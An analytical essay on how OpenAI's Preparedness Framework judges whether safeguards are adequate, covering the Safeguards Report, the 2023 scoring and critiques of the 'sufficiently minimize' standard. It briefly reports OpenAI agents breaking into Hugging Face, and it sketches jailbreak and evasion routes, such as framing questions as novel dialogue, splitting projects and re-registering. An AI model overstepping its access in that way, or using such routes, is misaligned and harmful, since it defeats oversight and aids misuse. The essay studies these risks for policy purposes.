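# How OpenAI Judges Whether a Model's Safeguards Are Adequate: The Standard in Its Safeguards Reports

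## What is a Safeguards Report, and when does OpenAI need one?

A Safeguards Report is an internal document in which OpenAI argues that the protections around a dangerous AI model are good enough. "Dangerous" here means that, without protections, the model could help someone cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, or cause them itself. The protections, which OpenAI calls safeguards, include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting who gets access, and limiting what the model can reach on a computer network.

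OpenAI needs such a report because of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities and decide what protection they call for. It issued the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI based its decisions on a score it gave each model after safety measures were applied. Only models that scored "high" or below could continue in development, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on 15 April 2025 and introduced the Safeguards Report. This version commits OpenAI not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. A footnote acknowledges a parallel with the updated Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a competitor.

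### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety measures. The law sets a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, and the risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed two hundred people would count under that document but would not meet the definition used for the Safeguards Report. When OpenAI published the newer document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious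 risks.

OpenAI looks for severe harm in three areas of capability, its Tracked Categories:

- biological and chemical capabilities, which could make weapons easier to create;
- cybersecurity capabilities, which could automate attacks on computer systems;
- AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

OpenAI adds a capability to the list only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that political persuasion does not meet these criteria, so it handles persuasion under other policies. A model would not need a Safeguards Report just because it was very good at political persuasion.

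Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High capability when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In biology and chemistry, this means it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model reaches Critical capability when it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, such as by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

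At the High threshold, OpenAI's guidelines differ by risk area. For biology and cybersecurity, they ask for both safeguards against misuse and security controls, which protect the model and the company's systems from intruders. For self-improvement, the specific guideline lists only security controls, although the general rule about adequate safeguards covers every High model.

### Why the question became pressing

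OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had previously relied on its models' limitations, rather than on safeguards, for confidence that they were safe to deploy in the tracked areas. It said its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

An argument that a model is too weak to cause severe harm needs only a good measurement of what the model can do. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters for this purpose whether a user can talk it out of a refusal. Once the model can help, capability tests can no longer show that it is safe. The argument then has to rest on whether the refusals, monitoring and access rules hold up against people trying to defeat them, which is harder to show. OpenAI thought this change was close. It described itself as "on the cusp" of systems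 that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place."

The argument from weakness no longer applies to at least one model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

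### From the first test to the decision

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a new model, and the concern is biology. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI starts with what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests it can run on every covered model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions about solving laboratory problems. Testers use the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may later draw out more capability.

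Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming, where specialists probe the model for dangerous behavior, or a study in a biology laboratory. The SAG weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its finding.

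OpenAI stated in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had the capability, even without direct evidence. This is the cautious way to handle an uncertain test, and it means that the existence of a Safeguards Report is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

If the SAG finds that the model has crossed the capability threshold, staff list the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. They then identify safeguards to address each one. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its performance and set an efficacy threshold, the level it must reach to count as working. OpenAI separately considers two main sources of harm: a malicious user, and a misaligned model, which takes harmful actions its developer and users did not intend.

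In the biology example, one route to harm might be a jailbreak, in which a user disguises a dangerous question so that the model answers it. The matching safeguard could be a second AI model that reads both requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Testers could try to get harmful exchanges past this second model and measure the share it catches. The efficacy threshold would be the minimum share it has to catch.

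The Safeguards Report brings this work together. It covers the routes to harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk (the risk that remains once they are in place), and any notable limitations. The report resembles an engineering safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers use safety cases for safety-critical systems, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying the method to AI, describes as systems whose failure could kill people or cause significant property damage. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a September 2026 post, and does not claim to have reached that standard.

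The SAG then considers the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report together. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different form of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by the board.

In practice, these steps can overlap. OpenAI committed to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, which would have left very little time to choose, build and test protections if work had begun only then. OpenAI had already described its work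 on stronger monitoring and more secure research environments on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

### When an old report is enough

Under version 2, the framework applies to a new or updated deployment only if the deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the associated risks. Otherwise, OpenAI can rely on earlier work and go ahead without a new report.

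OpenAI can reuse a Safeguards Report when it still addresses the risk from an updated model. Suppose a report covers a model with High capability in biology, and OpenAI releases a version with a better writing style in the same product, to the same users, and behind the same monitoring. If there is no sign that the new version is better at biology, the old report still covers it. OpenAI expects this to be common, and writes that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Similarly, if a model has not crossed the High threshold, a compressed or further-trained version of it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

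OpenAI approves a model together with the terms on which people can use it, so a decision to allow fine-tuning can make an existing Safeguards Report out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and some AI companies let customers do this with their own data. If OpenAI opens its High model to fine-tuning and changes nothing else, the model's Capabilities Report might look much the same. But the old Safeguards Report relied on refusals that OpenAI had trained and tested, and a customer's further training could weaken them. OpenAI therefore gives fine-tuning as an example of a change in deployment conditions that can make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", along with releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it.

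The rule also covers significant AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions) that OpenAI uses only inside the company, if they are a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. It also lists a dedicated "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response to models that have High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category and can act for long periods without human direction.

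Deciding when a report is needed takes a good deal of judgment. The terms "plausible", "significant" and "reasonably applicable" have no numerical thresholds, and the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that an old report still fits, nobody has to compile a new one, and the SAG may never see the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. As a partial remedy, OpenAI commits to reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence after release that they are not working as expected.

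### The internal report and the public system card

A Safeguards Report is a document for the SAG and OpenAI's decision-makers. It is separate from a system card, the public document that OpenAI issues with a model to describe tests, risks and safeguards. People outside the company usually learn about its safety work from system cards. Press coverage has confused the two documents. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that OpenAI would begin publishing Safeguards Reports and planned to release them with each new model.

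OpenAI's policy does not commit it to publishing the Safeguards Report. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the capability results, its reasons for deploying and, for a model beyond a High threshold, information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarize that information, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI's announcement is less clear than the policy. It described the two internal reports and then, in the next paragraph, said OpenAI would keep publishing its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier model, as it had for earlier models such as GPT-4o and o1. A reader could easily confuse those findings with the internal reports.

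OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, released with the model on 3 September, is a public document of this sort. It opens with what the company considers the most important points about the launch, including that the model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

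## How did the 2023 framework judge safety, and why was its scoring dropped?

Before April 2025, OpenAI had no Safeguards Report. It planned instead to grade a model's risk twice, first without its protections and then with them, and to check the second grade against a fixed limit. It called the protections "mitigations", which meant much the same as "safeguards" does now.

### Two grades and two rules

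OpenAI's beta framework had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (the ability to act, gain resources and copy itself with little human direction), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Risk in each category was graded low, medium, high or critical. In the last category, a model graded low was about as useful for making a weapon as a textbook or a search engine, and one graded medium gave meaningful help to experts. A model graded high could enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, to make a weapon, or help an expert develop a new kind of threat. A model graded critical could, among other things, enable anyone to make a known weapon. OpenAI described its estimates of these levels as "speculative" and expected to refine them.

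The first grade was for pre-mitigation risk. OpenAI planned to test models without mitigations, using tailored prompts and versions it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It wanted to find the "worst known case", meaning the most harm someone could get out of the model with the best methods known at the time. The second grade, for post-mitigation risk, came from running the same tests on the model with its mitigations switched on.

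OpenAI then applied two rules to the second grade:

- **Deployment:** "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."
- **Development:** Only models that OpenAI graded "high" or below after mitigations "can be developed further."

The development rule allowed work that made a model safer. The first grade determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. That makes sense, since a thief who copies a model can try to remove its mitigations.

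OpenAI included an imaginary case to show how this would work. A newly trained model is found to be high risk for persuasion, so OpenAI holds back its release. Staff propose mitigations, the SAG agrees, and leadership approves the plan. Staff test the model again and find that its risk is now medium. An outside auditor confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model. The decision to release depends almost entirely on the second round of tests.

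### The scorecard for GPT-4o

OpenAI published its grades in a "scorecard". One example is in its *GPT-4o System Card* (8 August 2024), which covers a model that works with text, images and sound.

| Category | Grade before mitigations | Some of the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | AI articles and chatbots on political topics outdid professional human writing in 3 of 12 cases, though not overall |
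| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, the model solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low | The model scored 69% on questions about practical biological know-how and troubleshooting, taking the consensus of ten answers |
| Model autonomy | Low | The model completed none of 100 trials on tasks that involved replicating itself and adapting, though it managed some of the steps |

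A model's overall grade was its highest grade in any category, so GPT-4o was graded medium. On the card's web page, OpenAI printed the deployment and development rules next to the key to the grades, so a reader could see that the release was within the limit for deployment.

However, the SAG's recommended grades were for GPT-4o before mitigations. A model rated medium without mitigations meets the deployment rule, so whether GPT-4o met it did not depend on how well its mitigations worked. This seems to have been normal in the years when OpenAI relied on its models' limitations for confidence that they were safe. If so, OpenAI never had to apply the rule to the hard case, in which a model is dangerous without its mitigations and its release depends on whether they work.

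### The "flawed approach"

OpenAI dropped the second round of tests in version 2. In the change log, it called it a "flawed approach" to repeat the capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place, and said it would examine each safeguard more closely instead. The one-sentence entry doesn't explain the flaw, but an example makes it fairly easy to see.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose OpenAI has a test of hazardous biological knowledge and treats a score of 50% or more as a sign of high risk. Without mitigations, the model scores 60%. After OpenAI trains it to refuse dangerous questions, it scores 4%. Then a user discovers that the model will answer if the questions look like dialogue for a novel, and it scores 58% when asked this way.

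The 4% measures how often the model correctly answers a dangerous question when someone asks it plainly. A person who gives up at the first refusal would learn very little from this model, and OpenAI could use the result to find topics where the refusal training had failed.

But the test gives no marks for either a refusal or a wrong answer, so a score of 4% could come from a model that doesn't know the material or from one that knows it and declines to share it. The trick with the novel raised the score to 58%, recovering 54 of the 56 points that refusal training had taken away, so the model still had nearly all the knowledge. Someone planning a mass-casualty attack has every reason to keep trying after a refusal, so 58% is the better estimate of what the model offers that person.

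The 58% also doesn't reflect whether the trick took ten minutes or six weeks to find, or whether OpenAI would have noticed the user's failed attempts and closed the account. Both matter a lot to the actual risk, and OpenAI can learn things like these by testing safeguards one at a time.

Re-running the test works better for some mitigations than for others. In 2023, OpenAI listed removing material from the training data as a possible mitigation. If a model trained this way scored 4% on plain questions and 6% when testers used every trick they could think of, the low scores would be decent evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

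The method has the opposite problem with another safeguard OpenAI listed, restricting a model to trusted users. The model would still score 60%, because limiting who can use it doesn't change its answers. OpenAI said such a restriction might be an effective way to bring a model back down to medium, but didn't explain how the same tests would show the improvement.

Monitoring has the same problem, because the 2023 method had no good way to record a reduction in risk that left capability unchanged. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A monitor that alerts staff to suspicious behavior could prevent a great deal of harm, but unless it also blocked answers, the model's score on a capability test would not change. OpenAI made a related point in the 2025 change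 log, writing that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

### Could the old method have been repaired?

To the 2023 text's credit, OpenAI wrote in it that it would look for the "worst known case" after mitigations as well as before them. Read strictly, this means the testers should have tried tricks of their own, and the score that counted in the example would have been 58%.

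On the strict reading, one working trick is enough to restore a model's score, so almost any model with dangerous knowledge fails the deployment rule, even if the trick is very hard to find and OpenAI would catch most people who tried it. On the loose reading, where the 4% counts, almost any model that has learned to refuse plain questions passes. The beta framework gave no guidance on how much effort testers should put in, so the grade could depend on a choice that readers of the scorecard would never see.

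OpenAI's sample scorecard in the same document looks closer to the loose reading, though it was only a template, with the letter X in place of most figures. In one entry, a model can complete some freelance jobs with assistance before mitigations and 0% of them afterwards. In another, mitigations reduce the model's persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. The template has no entry for how hard anyone tried to undo the mitigations.

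The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was broadly pleased with the beta version but warned that it depended on OpenAI honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Little gaming would be needed in the example, where a company could report the 4% truthfully, follow the deployment rule exactly, and still release a model that gives most of its hazardous knowledge to anyone who knows the trick.

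### OpenAI still assesses the remaining risk

OpenAI still judges how risky a model is with its safeguards in place, and a Safeguards Report should include an assessment of this remaining risk. In the change log, OpenAI wrote that the SAG assesses residual risk "net of safeguards", and it made leadership responsible for accepting whatever risk is left. This is close to the 2023 idea of post-mitigation risk, which OpenAI described as its way of tracking the overall "net output" of its work on capabilities and safety.

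Unlike the 2023 framework, version 2 does not require anyone to turn the assessment into a grade. The SAG instead decides whether it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI publishes no scale for residual risk, and the framework sets no score that rules out deployment.

The 2023 sample scorecard had one column for risk before mitigations and another for risk after them. When OpenAI announced version 2, it described the Capabilities Report as the new name for the scorecard, but the report continues only the first column, since it deals with whether a model has crossed a threshold. The judgment that would have filled the second column is now made in the internal Safeguards Report and the SAG's review.

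Even the first column changed a little. In 2023, OpenAI said it would test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. In 2025, it committed to using a version that almost never refuses, and it mentioned fine-tuning for cases where attackers could fine-tune the model themselves, such as when it planned to release the weights. The newer approach fits the test to the attacker OpenAI expects, but it could miss capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out.

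### What OpenAI gained and what outsiders lost

OpenAI presented the 2025 changes as "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk. It has a good case as far as the quality of the evidence goes, because studying how long a safeguard holds out against skilled attackers, and how quickly staff respond when it fails, should reveal much more about the danger than running the same test again. The new method can also credit protections that the old one couldn't detect.

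Dropping the scores left outsiders without a simple rule to hold OpenAI to. If OpenAI had graded a model high after mitigations and released it anyway, any reader of the scorecard could have pointed to the breach. If OpenAI now reports that a filter stops 90% of attempts to get dangerous information (another invented figure), a reader can't tell from the framework whether 90% is enough. OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard case by case and doesn't promise to publish it.

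But the old rule was weaker than it looked, because outsiders could check that the published grade met the rule but had to trust OpenAI about the grade itself. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, criticizes the framework as "self-policed and self-defined" and warns that business interests could influence the grades.

Independent audits could have reduced that problem. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit the scorecard tests and related mitigations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. In version 2, OpenAI committed to outside testing only where it judges that a deployment warrants such testing and good testers are available. For outsiders who want to check OpenAI's conclusions, losing the promise of audits may be as serious as losing the grades.

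Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of version 2 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and concluded that the framework demands no safety measures. They also argued that by removing the terms "low" and "medium", OpenAI encourages the deployment of models with medium capability for severe harm without additional safeguards.

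The second argument is hard to accept as a criticism of the change, because the 2023 rule expressly allowed OpenAI to deploy models graded medium. Coggins and colleagues give the example of o1, which was graded medium for biological and chemical risk, but OpenAI released it before version 2. OpenAI said it dropped the two lower grades because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This is plausible, since it could deploy both low and medium models, and the line that mattered was between medium and high.

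Their stronger, broader point is that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the SAG's recommendations or act without them. The same power existed in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that leadership could make decisions without the SAG's participation. So the fixed rule could not by itself stop anyone from releasing a model, but it made a violation easier to recognize.

OpenAI's criticism of its old tests also doesn't explain why it dropped the limit. The "flawed approach" was a way of measuring risk, and OpenAI could have replaced it with better evidence while still publishing a grade for the remaining risk. In OpenAI's defense, the old grades described what a model could help someone do, which doesn't translate neatly into a judgment about monitoring or trusted access. A new scale would have needed new definitions, and if those were poor, a precise-looking grade could have given the public false confidence.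 But that is a reason to design the scale carefully, and OpenAI didn't raise it in the change log.

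## What does "sufficiently minimize" require?

Under the 2023 rule, a reader could compare a published grade with a published limit. Since April 2025, the rule has instead allowed OpenAI to deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) described the change as OpenAI being willing to consider releasing high-risk models as long as it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. How strict the new rule is depends on how small the remaining risk has to be.

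OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize". Strictly, to minimize a risk is to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" means that something less will do. OpenAI also varies the wording, saying in one place that safeguards must "sufficiently reduce" the risk and in another that the aim is to keep residual risks at "acceptable levels". Readers have to infer the meaning from the procedure, which takes up two short sections of the framework, and from the examples in an appendix.

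### Routes, safeguards and thresholds

To choose safeguards, staff list the plausible routes to severe harm, assign safeguards to each route, and set a measure and an efficacy threshold for every safeguard.

Suppose the model has High capability in biology and OpenAI wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. (The details and numbers are invented.) Staff list three routes to harm: a user disguises dangerous questions, a user splits a weapons project into many harmless-looking questions, or a banned user returns under a new name. They choose a filter that must catch 95% of disguised questions. They add a monitor that reviews each account's questions over several weeks and must flag 80% of the split projects that testers stage. They also choose an identity check to keep banned users out, which testers can beat no more than once in fifty tries.

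Every route now has a safeguard with a numerical threshold, but these thresholds don't establish the overall level of risk. If the filter has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, and an attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If OpenAI closes the account at the first blocked attempt and the attacker can't open another, the chance falls to 5%. The filter meets its threshold in both cases. OpenAI doesn't explain in the framework how staff should choose thresholds or use them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

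### What the SAG reads and what it can find

A Safeguards Report should match the routes to harm with safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any important limitations. OpenAI doesn't include efficacy thresholds in this list, although a report could hardly describe a safeguard's efficacy properly without them. OpenAI also doesn't say what happens if a safeguard misses its threshold. The SAG could still find the safeguards sufficient, perhaps because another protection makes up for the weak one.

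The SAG bases its decision on the model's level of capability, the risks described in OpenAI's threat model (its account of who could cause severe harm and how), the safeguards in place and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from other developers' models. These grounds do not include the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of delay. On a plain reading, a member who thought that a model would cure diseases could not count that toward the sufficiency of its safeguards.

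The SAG can recommend deployment only if it is "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Its other two options are to ask for further evaluation, or to find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a group that is unsure can't recommend deployment and has to ask for more evidence or more protection. However, the three options don't include a finding that no form of deployment would be safe enough. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm.

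### The test in the appendix

The framework comes closest to a test of sufficiency in Appendix C. For misuse, OpenAI writes that it can meet the standard if "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm are sufficiently addressed", with at least one of three claims covering each vector, or route to harm. The claims are that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop or catch them before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale, and that the people with access won't use the model in a dangerous way.

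A parallel test for misaligned models has five claims OpenAI can make: the model can't carry out tasks on its own, it reliably applies human values, it follows instructions that rule out severe harm, people and AI monitors would detect and stop harmful actions, or the model lacks the access it would need to do the damage.

Under both tests, every plausible known route must have at least one claim that sufficiently addresses it. This is demanding because a report that lists ten routes fails if one is inadequately addressed, however well it covers the other nine. The tests are more lenient about each individual route, which passes with a single adequate protection even if that protection has no backup.

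OpenAI has since become more wary of relying on one protection. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone. It now describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The 2025 appendix also allows for layers, but under its wording a company could have argued that its safeguards were adequate based on isolation alone, if the isolation was good enough.

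Assessing each route separately can also hide the total risk. Suppose a report lists 40 independent routes, and the safeguards cut the yearly chance of severe harm through each one to 1 in 10,000. A reviewer might well call each route sufficiently addressed, but the combined chance is about 1 in 250 a year. The natural place to catch this is the assessment of residual risk, which covers the whole deployment, but OpenAI doesn't require that assessment to be numerical.

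The appendix's details are also not binding. OpenAI calls its examples of safeguards and tests illustrative, says that many of the techniques need further research, and warns against treating the examples as a "definitive checklist". It says the test itself "can" establish sufficiency, which leaves room for other arguments.

### Which routes count?

OpenAI doesn't define "plausible" for routes, but it does define the word for deciding which capabilities to track, where a risk is plausible if it is possible to identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. By that definition, a route needn't be likely, and OpenAI notes elsewhere that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. But a reviewer could also take "plausible" to mean "likely enough to worry about" and exclude routes that require unusual skill and patience, which would make the list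 much shorter.

The word "known" appears in the appendix but not in the three steps for choosing safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the whole approach of listing routes to harm and covering them, because it assumes that people can foresee the ways things might go wrong. He accepted that this can work for models whose behavior people can anticipate, but thought it would fail for a system that is smarter or knows more than the people making the list. He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", which the 2023 framework treated as a separate risk category.

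A limit like this is hard to avoid because nobody can test a safeguard against a route that nobody has thought of. A rule that required such tests would either block every release or lead teams to pretend they had met it. General protections such as monitoring and restricted access may also stop attacks that nobody anticipated. But the limit gives teams an incentive to search less hard, since finding fewer routes leaves them with fewer to cover and an easier report to write. The SAG has to approve the threat models, which helps, but OpenAI doesn't specify how thorough the search must be.

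Other companies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 10% for its commitments to look for new kinds of risk.

### Two reviewers and one report

Suppose two members of the SAG read the same Safeguards Report and agree on everything in it, including an estimate that the deployment carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of severe harm each year. One would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and so would conclude that the model is 50 times safer than it needs to be and that the SAG should recommend deployment. The other would accept only 1 in 1,000,000, and so would conclude that the risk is 20 times too high and the safeguards are insufficient.

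Their limits differ by a factor of 1,000. If severe harm means 5,000 deaths, the lenient limit permits an average of five deaths a year from each deployment, and the strict limit permits one every 200 years. If OpenAI ran 20 such deployments for ten years each, all exactly at the limit and independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% under the lenient limit and 0.02% under the strict one.

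The framework gives no basis for choosing between the two reviewers. Both accept OpenAI's definition of severe harm and agree that every safeguard met its efficacy threshold. The strict reviewer can point to the word "minimize", and the lenient reviewer to "sufficiently". OpenAI says that it evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur", but it sets no maximum and doesn't specify whether to count the chance per year, per model, or across all its models. If the SAG's members can't agree, its chair makes the group's decision, but that doesn't show which reviewer is right.

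Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept. None of the 12 companies they studied stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of severity and probability, or set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI's overall score of 33% was just behind Anthropic's 34% and well above the median of 18%, and it got the highest mark for describing in words what safeguards against misuse should achieve. The scores are for published commitments, and the researchers acknowledge that a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

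The standard also needs a number for "confident", and OpenAI doesn't state how confident the SAG has to be. Suppose the SAG agrees on a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a reviewer is 70% sure that the true risk is below it. The reviewer sees a 30% chance that the safeguards are much weaker than they looked in testing and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall chance of severe harm is then about 1 in 330, roughly 300 times the limit. The reviewer would have to be about 99.9% sure for this doubt to add no more risk than the limit allows. In a case like this one, the missing confidence level matters more than the exact limit.

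### Risk from other developers' models

To assess baseline risk, the SAG reviews other developers' deployments of models that have crossed the capability thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those developers protect them. The result can therefore change even if OpenAI's model and safeguards stay the same.

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's model would create a 1 in 200 yearly chance of severe harm if it were the only one of its kind. Another company then releases an equally capable model with hardly any protection. Most people who would have misused OpenAI's model can now use the rival's, so OpenAI's release might add only 1 in 10,000 to the existing risk. A reviewer who measures the total risk from OpenAI's model would still find 1 in 200, while one who measures only the risk its release adds would find a fiftyfold improvement, even though OpenAI had done nothing to make its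 model safer.

OpenAI leans toward counting the added risk, and lists a "focus on marginal risk" among the things it clarified in 2025. There is a reasonable case for this, because withholding a model does little good if equivalent help is already freely available. But if several companies reason this way, each can correctly call its own contribution small while the total risk becomes very large. Stelling and colleagues make a related criticism of clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let a company judge its safeguards relative to its competitors'. They argue that these clauses tie the standard to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk.

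OpenAI decides whether a model has High capability in biology by comparing it with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline. A rival's release therefore can't remove a model's High classification, but it can lead the SAG to judge the model's safeguards more generously. A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements in response to a rival's release, if it acknowledges this publicly and meets other conditions. It is unclear how much weight the SAG can give to baseline risk before those conditions apply.

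### Is the standard circular?

OpenAI may deploy a model when its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Safeguards do that when they sufficiently address each route to harm, and the SAG decides what is sufficient. Because these definitions all rely on the idea of sufficiency, a reader can't work out from them how much risk OpenAI would accept. OpenAI applies the same phrase to Critical models during development, for which it had not yet specified safeguards in 2025. The phrase would fit a model of any degree of danger equally well, which suggests that it doesn't set a level of safety by itself.

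Mowshowitz made a similar point more bluntly, summarizing the rules on misaligned models as requiring the company to show that the model wouldn't succeed in causing the harm, "however you want to show that". He conceded that it is hard to argue with a rule that permits deployment only if the model can't cause severe harm, but he questioned whether the defenses would work.

The objection is right that the standard doesn't set a limit on the remaining risk, but the standard still prohibits some releases. OpenAI would clearly violate it by releasing a model after staff had identified a plausible route to mass casualties and assigned no safeguard to it. It would also violate the standard by justifying a release with the model's commercial value instead of evidence about its safeguards. The "stronger requirements" that OpenAI announced in 2025 specify what staff must examine, but not how much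 risk may remain.

### Would a precise standard guarantee anything?

Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework demands no safety measures, partly because it is vague and partly because of how they define "demand". Their method uses affordance theory, the study of what an object lets people do or stops them from doing. On their scale, a document "requests" an action if people can work around the request, and "demands" it only if they can't.

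This is a very hard test for any voluntary policy to pass. Even a promise never to accept a yearly chance of severe harm above 1 in 1,000,000 would count as a request on this scale, because OpenAI's leadership could ignore or change it. A precise limit would make violations easy to recognize but wouldn't prevent them, so the finding is mostly about enforcement.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation, which could matter a great deal. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which addresses that law, applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. A regulator could check a numerical limit,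 or at least demand the calculation behind it, but would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to sufficiently minimize a risk.

### The case for judgment

There are good reasons not to write a number into the framework. No one has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. An estimate would depend on how many people want to cause mass harm, how skilled they are, how often they would choose this model, and how often they would fail for other reasons. Experts could differ tenfold on each of these, which could put their final estimates 10,000 times apart. Staff could therefore meet even a rigorous-looking limit, such as 1 in 1,000,000, by choosing convenient assumptions.

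Testing can't easily show that attacks on a safeguard very rarely succeed. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to beat a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000,000, they would need about three million failed attempts in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried, and real attackers may be more inventive.

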